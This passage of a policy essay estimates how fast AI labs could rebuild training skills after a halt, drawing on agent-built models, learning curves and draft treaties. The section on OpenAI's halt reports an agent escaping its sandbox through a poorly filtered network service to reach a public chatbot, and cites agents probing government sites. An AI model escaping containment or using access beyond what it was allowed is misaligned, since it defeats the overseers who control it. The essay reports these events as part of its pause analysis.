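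The researcher and the agents started with an empty code repository and used general libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, but no existing pretraining framework. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, including the training software, the data processing and the model's design. 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a detailed account from a Chinese outlet, adds that they used popular open-source projects as examples. All the data were public, and Mirendil neither bought data nor generated any with a model. It also did not train its model, Mirendil-Base, on another model's outputs, so it did not catch up by copying other models, the way some Chinese developers may have.

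The project cost less than $10 million, including agent usage, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final run. Rank and colleagues put the rental price of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. At the lower price, $10 million would pay for 4 million chip-hours, or an average of about 1,600 chips for the whole period. Mirendil may have paid less or used other chips. But training Llama 3 took about 21 million chip-hours in 54 days alone, so one researcher with agents has probably not yet had to manage a run of that size.

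Mirendil tested how well five models predicted code from seven outside repositories. It measured this by cross-entropy, the same kind of quantity as the training loss, so lower is better. Kimi K3 came first with 0.193 and Mirendil-Base second with 0.222. Mirendil-Base beat GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model and Nvidia's Nemotron-550B, which all came from established developers with far larger teams.

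字母榜 objects that the comparison understates Kimi K3's lead. Post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting raw text, because it teaches the model to give useful answers. Kimi K3 predicted the code better than Mirendil-Base even though only Kimi K3 had been through post-training. The same objection would make Mirendil-Base's wins over any other post-trained model in the comparison less impressive. A model specialized in code should also do well against general-purpose models on a test of code.

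The test also measures only how well the model predicts code. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) points out that this can't show whether the model could deliver a working software fix. Mirendil has since post-trained the model into Fern, which it offers for coding and research.

The agents ran the experiments and diagnosed the failures, but the researcher still chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, and intervened at important moments. Mirendil concludes that the main limits are now computation, data and the judgment of the person in charge, rather than the size of the team.

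The company had plenty of such judgment available. Its founders are Behnam Neyshabur, who co-led a team at Anthropic that wanted to build an AI scientist, and Harsh Mehta, who started Anthropic's effort to automate AI research. Its roughly 20 employees came from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The lone researcher could presumably ask them for advice, so a hospital or a chip designer that hired one engineer and rented the same agents might not get the same result.

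The method may work for larger models. 杨 (2026) reports in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* that Mirendil had completed 80% of the training of a larger model and 19% of an even larger one, with results in line with its forecasts. The biggest will have between 2 and 10 trillion parameters. If that run succeeds, it will be much stronger evidence about frontier training than Mirendil-Base, because it will probably use a far larger cluster.

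### Recipe, agent or judgment

Mirendil's result may have depended mostly on public recipes, on knowledge in the agents, or on the researcher's judgment. If work stopped, the published recipes would survive and the stored agents would not change, but the researcher would get out of practice or leave.

Public recipes explain a good deal of this. A year earlier, Marin, a project that trains models in public, had managed with almost as few people. By June, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the team was down to one full-time engineer and a few doctoral students who advised when their dissertations allowed. Their 32-billion-parameter model was the best fully open base model on release, and it beat Google's Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 tests. The engineers mostly reused the data mixture and schedule from their smaller model, and they ran on Google's chips without trouble.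 Marin's retrospective aims to record what failed and why the team changed course, as well as the final settings. This should help a later team more than a polished recipe would, because it also covers what to do when the recipe stops working.

Hugging Face's estimate that two or three people could now pretrain Llama 3 fits this history. Mirendil's reduction from a few people to one is therefore smaller than a comparison with a department of hundreds suggests. The harder part was doing it with a bigger model and new code in three and a half months. Meta took nine months to rebuild its pretraining software, though for a much larger operation.

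Results also depend heavily on the agent. In Singularity-Bench, every agent had the same starting files, the same chips and no internet or human adviser, yet the index ranged from 0.22 to 1.25. Some of this spread comes from the program around the model, since GLM 5.3 scored 0.66 with Claude Code and 0.37 with Codex. But the strongest agents evidently had knowledge that the others lacked or could not use. Much of it must have come from public text, since Opus 5.5 could use Muon without looking it up, which shows that an agent can both store published recipes and apply them.

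There is no comparable evidence on how much the human's judgment contributed. A good experiment would give Mirendil's agents and budget to someone who had never trained a large model, and to an expert who had not done so for two years. If both succeeded, the loss of skill in a halt would hardly matter as long as the agents remained available. Singularity-Bench suggests that agents can work without human judgment for 12 hours on a task with a clear score, but in a three-month project someone also has to decide how to measure success.

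### Agents as a store of know-how

In the forgetting model, a stored agent has a retention rate of 1. It loses value only by becoming obsolete, for instance when a new generation of chips needs software it wasn't trained on.

In the earlier example of a run that needs 20 skills, each known by two people, the laboratory had about a 15% chance of keeping them all. If an agent could supply a missing skill nine times out of ten, the chance of losing a given skill would fall from 9% to 0.9%, and the chance of still having all 20 would rise to 0.991²⁰, or about 83%.

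But nine times out of ten is too hopeful for the skills that matter most. When people leave, they take the knowledge they never wrote down, which an agent trained mainly on public text is least likely to have. Copies of an agent also share the same gaps, so a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same fault, whereas an engineer who misses it may have a colleague with different experience who recognises it. A laboratory would therefore do better to keep several different models.

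A laboratory could also give its agents the know-how that public text leaves out. A model may be able to put experts' unstated rules into words by reading records of their work, as in Cho and colleagues' study of tutors. A laboratory has such records in its logs, code changes and staff discussions. Mirendil says Fern can take in up to 10 million tokens at once, enough for several days of logs from a failed run together with the code and results, but this doesn't establish that it can reliably find the relevant line. If the laboratory had saved the records, a returning engineer could ask such a model what the team did the last time the loss behaved in a certain way.

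Work done by agents leaves better records than work done by people. Zhou and colleagues explained Opus 5.5's results by reading its session logs and code in full, which no one could do with an engineer's thoughts. Agents also need written instructions. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a software product that agents built from an empty repository, starting in August 2025. One of the first files was a guide for agents on how to work in the repository, which an agent also wrote. As laboratories hand more work to agents, some habits that used to pass from person to person will end up in such files.

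But the same change concentrates the remaining human skill in fewer people. If one researcher makes all the decisions in a project, the project loses its human judgment when that person leaves. And if agents write 99% of the code, perhaps no one at the laboratory has read most of it.

### If an agreement forbids strong models

All of this assumes that laboratories are allowed to use their agents for training work. Governments that halted frontier training because they feared AI systems building their successors might well forbid using strong models for this work too. The effect of such a ban would depend on when it applied.

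A ban that lasted only as long as the halt would do limited harm, because the laboratory would keep the models in storage and could use them again from the first day of the rebuild. During the halt, engineers who were allowed small experiments would have to do them by hand, so they would complete fewer experiments but get more practice.

The worst arrangement for human skill would be to allow agents during the halt and forbid them during the rebuild. Agents would then run the small experiments, and people would start the first large run without recent practice or help from agents.

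A ban on strong models in both periods would leave the laboratory with its people, its papers and its code. People's skills would have been fading since they handed the work to agents, possibly long before the halt. If engineers stopped writing training code a year before a two-year halt and lost 4% of their hands-on experience a month, as Lockheed did, they would have 23% of it left when work resumed, compared with 38% if they had written code until the halt began. On a 20% learning curve, the same work would take about 60% more effort instead of 37%. They would also have to understand software that agents wrote.

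Even a team that had forgotten nothing would work more slowly without agents. A ban therefore lengthens both R₀, the rebuild time with every skill intact, and the delay caused by forgetting. Estimates of rebuild time based on today's agents would be too low for both.

An agreement might allow weaker models. In Singularity-Bench, agents built on open-weight models averaged 0.53 on the index, compared with 1.01 for those built on proprietary models. With the right program around it, one open-weight model beat the human recipe for pretraining, but none came close in reinforcement learning. Models limited to about that level could usefully help engineers write and speed up pretraining code, but engineers would have to find the silent faults in post-training themselves. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce this limit, because anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it privately.

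## Pauses so far and estimates of the time to rebuild

No frontier laboratory has yet stopped training for long enough to show what its engineers would forget. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed their largest training runs for a while in 2026, and researchers have drafted agreements that would ban such runs for years or decades.

### OpenAI's halt and Anthropic's delay

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of its sandbox, a closed environment with restricted internet access. While looking up information for its task, it used a poorly filtered network service to reach a public chatbot, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The halt lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI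 risk* (2026).

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had already paused frontier training that summer and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

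ChatGPT and OpenAI's API ran throughout the September halt, so many of the engineers who look after the company's chips presumably had their usual work to do. The company planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on task, rather than resuming the one in which the agent had escaped.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation given by Dario Amodei, the chief executive. No incident prompted the decision. One reader asked whether the delay fell in a natural gap between runs, when the company would have been busy with post-training anyway, and no public information rules that out.

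Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that smaller experiments continued at Anthropic and that Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security and monitoring. It had already moved dozens of people from the same teams indefinitely.

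### Why such pauses show little about forgetting

Evidence from other industries suggests that a laboratory that pauses work but keeps most of its staff loses perhaps 2–6% of its experience a month. At that rate it would lose 1–2% in eleven days and 3–8% in six weeks. If each doubling of experience cuts the work needed by 20%, a six-week pause would make the next model take 1–3% more work, which adds one to three days to a job that normally takes four months.

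A loss of 1–3% would be too small to detect at a company changing as fast as Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. A pace that doubles in a year rises by about 6% a month, which would hide such a loss. OpenAI also changed its safeguards before it resumed, so if its first weeks back were slow, the new safeguards might be the reason.

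The transfers at Anthropic could become more informative than the delay. If engineers who have spent a year on security went back to pretraining, the company could compare them with their own earlier records on how often they needed help and how long they took to find a fault. It would have to decide in advance what to record, because the interesting failures are rare.

### How six weeks becomes two or three days

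The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because of Anthropic's delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of two to three days and adds that the group's model probably underestimates this figure slightly.

The group uses a model of AI "takeoff", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. In such a model, postponing one pretraining run delays progress only slightly as long as research continues. As a rough illustration (not the group's own calculation), if the postponed model would have made research 6% faster, the laboratory loses 6% of 42 days' progress without it, or about two and a half days.

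Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on better models. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A 14-day wait therefore has a larger effect than a single 42-day delay, because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay is limited because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

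Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring a position in a race, while Lifland is estimating when AI will reach a dangerous level, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they seem to disagree about how much of the delay the continuing research can recover. Lifland estimates more than nine-tenths, and Amodei expects far less.

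A delay in pretraining the next model would delay dangerous capabilities by almost as long if they require a stronger base model, but hardly at all if laboratories can reach them by post-training the base models they have. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a related idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers would agree not to train models that predict text better than some limit. Pachocki lists progress outside pretraining among the idea's weaknesses, and Larsen and colleagues prefer other ways of slowing down.

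The figure of two to three days measures progress that a busy laboratory postpones. It therefore can't be used to estimate the effects of a long halt, in which research would also stop and skills would start to fade.

### What proposals for long halts assume

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit both training and research, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

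DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about ten times the upper limit, so no one could legally repeat it by the same methods. Experiments on data mixtures, at around 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, would fall far below the lower limit. A cluster of 16,384 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 42 hours. At Llama 3's failure rate, it would have about 14 failures in that time. Engineers with permission for such a run could practise starting a big cluster and recovering from broken chips, but they would get no experience of problems that appear only after several weeks of training.

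A limit on computation alone would weaken as methods improved. Magic matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the computation, or roughly 2 × 10²³ operations, which is below the ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that advances frontier AI. Inspectors would check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods, and a new method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

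Scher and colleagues' plan for enforcing the research ban relies on the skills being rare. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Tacit knowledge helps the treaty because a secret project would have to recruit from this known group. AI agents weaken this assumption. If one researcher with agents can do what used to take a department, as Mirendil-Base suggests for models below the frontier, a secret project needs far fewer recruits.

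Another proposal, published shortly before the meeting of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Governments would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled, well-funded team that broke the rules would still need two to three years to build gravely dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The author chose two to three years because such estimates are uncertain and the true figure should still be at least one year, to give slow institutions time to react.

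Governments could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips or by destroying the parameters of the strongest models. The author thinks they should destroy at least those of GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. They could also tighten the limit later, for example if someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient.

The proposal assumes that a team breaking the rules is skilled. This is the cautious choice because inspectors can count chips but can't measure how much an engineer has forgotten. Any forgetting would be an extra margin of safety.

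How a halt ends also affects who keeps their skills. A 2026 paper on that subject recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for resuming, with a right of withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. Scher and colleagues would keep the limits until alignment research had a record of success over several years, among other possible conditions. A company might well pay its specialists to stay if it expected to resume in three years, but it would have little reason to do so under an open-ended ban. Companies could not rely on the end date of the 2026 paper's fixed period, however, because the conditions for resuming might take years more to meet.

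### An illustrative rebuild

A simple formula for the rebuild time is

R = max(H, G) + T

H is the time to get the hardware working again, G is the time to redo the engineering, and T is the length of the final run. Engineers can prepare code and data while technicians repair the data centre, so only the longer of H and G counts towards the time to rebuild.

Suppose the hardware takes three months, the engineering takes four if no one has forgotten anything, and the final run takes two. If the hardware and engineering work start at the same time, the rebuild takes six months. All three durations are guesses, chosen to be of the same order of magnitude as those of the projects described earlier.

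On a 20% learning curve, the engineering takes G = 4 × x^(−0.32) months, where x is the share of experience left. With half the experience left, it takes five months. With 3% left, as after a year at the highest early estimate of the rate of forgetting in the Liberty shipyards, it takes about twelve.

The table assumes that experience fades by 4% a month, the rate for Lockheed's TriStar. In the columns where half the staff leave, half the experience goes with them on the first day. The columns with agents assume, as another guess, that stored agents and the records they can search preserve half of the original experience for as long as the halt lasts. The rest fades as it does without agents.

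| Idle period | Staff stay, no agents | Half leave, no agents | Staff stay, agents | Half leave, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.7 months | 7.9 months | 6.3 months | 6.6 months |
| 5 years | 10.8 months | 13.0 months | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 10 years | 21.4 months | 26.2 months | 7.0 months | 7.0 months |

These assumptions make little difference after one idle year. Forgetting adds less than two months even in the worst case, and losing half the staff delays the work more than the idle year itself does.

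After a halt of five or ten years, the time to rebuild depends mainly on whether agents, which don't forget, have kept a good part of the know-how. However long the halt lasts, the engineering takes at most five months if they preserve half of it, and at most about eight and a half months if they preserve only a tenth. Without agents, the engineering time keeps growing with the length of the halt.

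The estimates for a ten-year pause without agents are probably too high. The formula makes the work grow without limit as experience approaches zero, but newcomers do learn to train models. Meta rebuilt its pretraining software in nine months, and Magic went from failed attempts to a strong base model in less than two years. But both companies worked in an active field, and after ten idle years a newcomer could not hire anyone with recent experience.

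The slope of the learning curve matters almost as much as the agents do. If each doubling of experience cut labour by 35–40%, as it did at Lockheed, then without agents the engineering after five idle years would take 18 to 24 months instead of about nine. The monthly loss is also uncertain. The same engineering would take about six months at a loss of 2% a month and about thirteen at 6%.

Lost know-how can add almost nothing to the rebuild time if the hardware must also be replaced. If an agreement dismantled the data centres and new ones took two years to build, the rebuild would take 26 months in every case but one, which would take only a few days longer. A government that wanted a slow rebuild would therefore delay it more dependably by removing the hardware than by waiting for people to forget.

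A smooth formula also leaves out sudden failures. If a fault like SmolLM3's duplicated random seeds went unnoticed until the end of the final run, repeating the run would add two months, which is more than forgetting adds in any of the one-year cases in the table.

The formula also counts agents only as a store of know-how, although they do much of the work too. If the engineering took eight months by hand instead of four, banning agents during the rebuild would raise the five-year estimate from 10.8 months to 19.6, even if no staff had left. A treaty that banned strong agents would slow a rebuild more through the loss of their labour than through forgetting.

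### The old frontier and the dangerous level

Regaining the old frontier may not be dangerous in itself, since those models were already in use before the halt. To estimate a breakout time, one has to add F, the time from the old frontier to the dangerous level:

breakout time ≈ R + F

The breakout-time proposal's author guessed in September 2026 that AI was one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace. If F is 18 months, a team resuming after five years without agents would need about 29 months, compared with 24 if it had forgotten nothing, so forgetting would account for a sixth of the total. If the dangerous level were only one more training run away and F were three months, the team would need about 14 months, compared with nine if it had forgotten nothing. Forgetting would then account for a third of the total, but the total would be well short of the two-to-three-year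 target.

The summed estimate of rebuilding time is too high if the old models survive, because a laboratory that still has its best model can try to improve it without first training an equal one. It could start post-training within weeks, with far fewer chips, and use the same model to help prepare the next pretraining run. The proposal to destroy the strongest models is partly meant to prevent this.

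The sum may be too low if forgetting also lengthens F. No published recipe exists for work beyond the old frontier, and progress there depends on telling good experiments from bad, a skill that people can only partly maintain by working on small models. But if people found better methods during the halt, legally or not, both R and F would shrink. At the usual rate of threefold a year, five years of progress would cut the computation needed by a factor of more than 200, so research that continued despite a ban could easily outweigh the effect of what engineers had forgotten.

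### What follows for a treaty

Slow rebuilding helps maintain a halt because it gives inspectors more time to notice new staff, power use or chips, and governments more time to respond. But the effect is small for a short halt. After one year, a laboratory would need about seven months to regain the old frontier, only a few weeks more than if it had forgotten nothing. Governments that need a year to react could not rely on lost know-how for that time and would have to get it from limits on chips and stored models.

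The same delay is a disadvantage for anyone who expects to resume. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues for pauses in which a company moves its staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. Such a pause needs people who can return to their old work quickly, and a company that could not restart would take a much bigger risk by stopping. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to last an extremely long time, because people won't forget something so valuable. The calculation supports her on know-how, since even its worst-case delay is a little over two years.

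Forgetting causes more trouble between countries if one side forgets faster. Suppose two countries halt for five years without agents. One lets its teams move to other work, though the staff remain available, while the other keeps its teams fully in practice. When the halt ends, the first needs 10.8 months to regain the old frontier and the second needs six. Amodei says the current US lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a gap of almost five months could wipe out most of that lead or nearly double it. The real gap might be larger, because a team in practice would probably also find improvements.

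A country might gain this advantage without breaking any rule. The exemption for self-driving cars would let a country with a large car industry keep many engineers training neural networks on big clusters. Any country could do the same by applying for enough runs below 10²⁴ operations. Its rivals would see this and want practice runs of their own. Each country could honestly call its runs a precaution, but together the runs would preserve the skills that the treaty was supposed to let fade.

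Negotiators could deal with this by giving both sides equal practice. They could allow each side the same number of monitored runs, or have engineers from both sides work on the runs together, which would also let each side see how capable the other still was. However, this would shorten the breakout time for everyone. Forbidding practice altogether would lengthen it but increase the reward for cheating, since a secret team that stayed in practice would face rivals who had not.

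Stored agents would make the two sides more equal. If each side had agents that preserved half of its know-how, the side that broke up its teams would need 6.9 months instead of 10.8, and its disadvantage would shrink to less than a month. Destroying the strongest models would remove that protection. It would slow a breakout for everyone, but it would also make human practice more valuable, which is harder for inspectors to see than a data centre.
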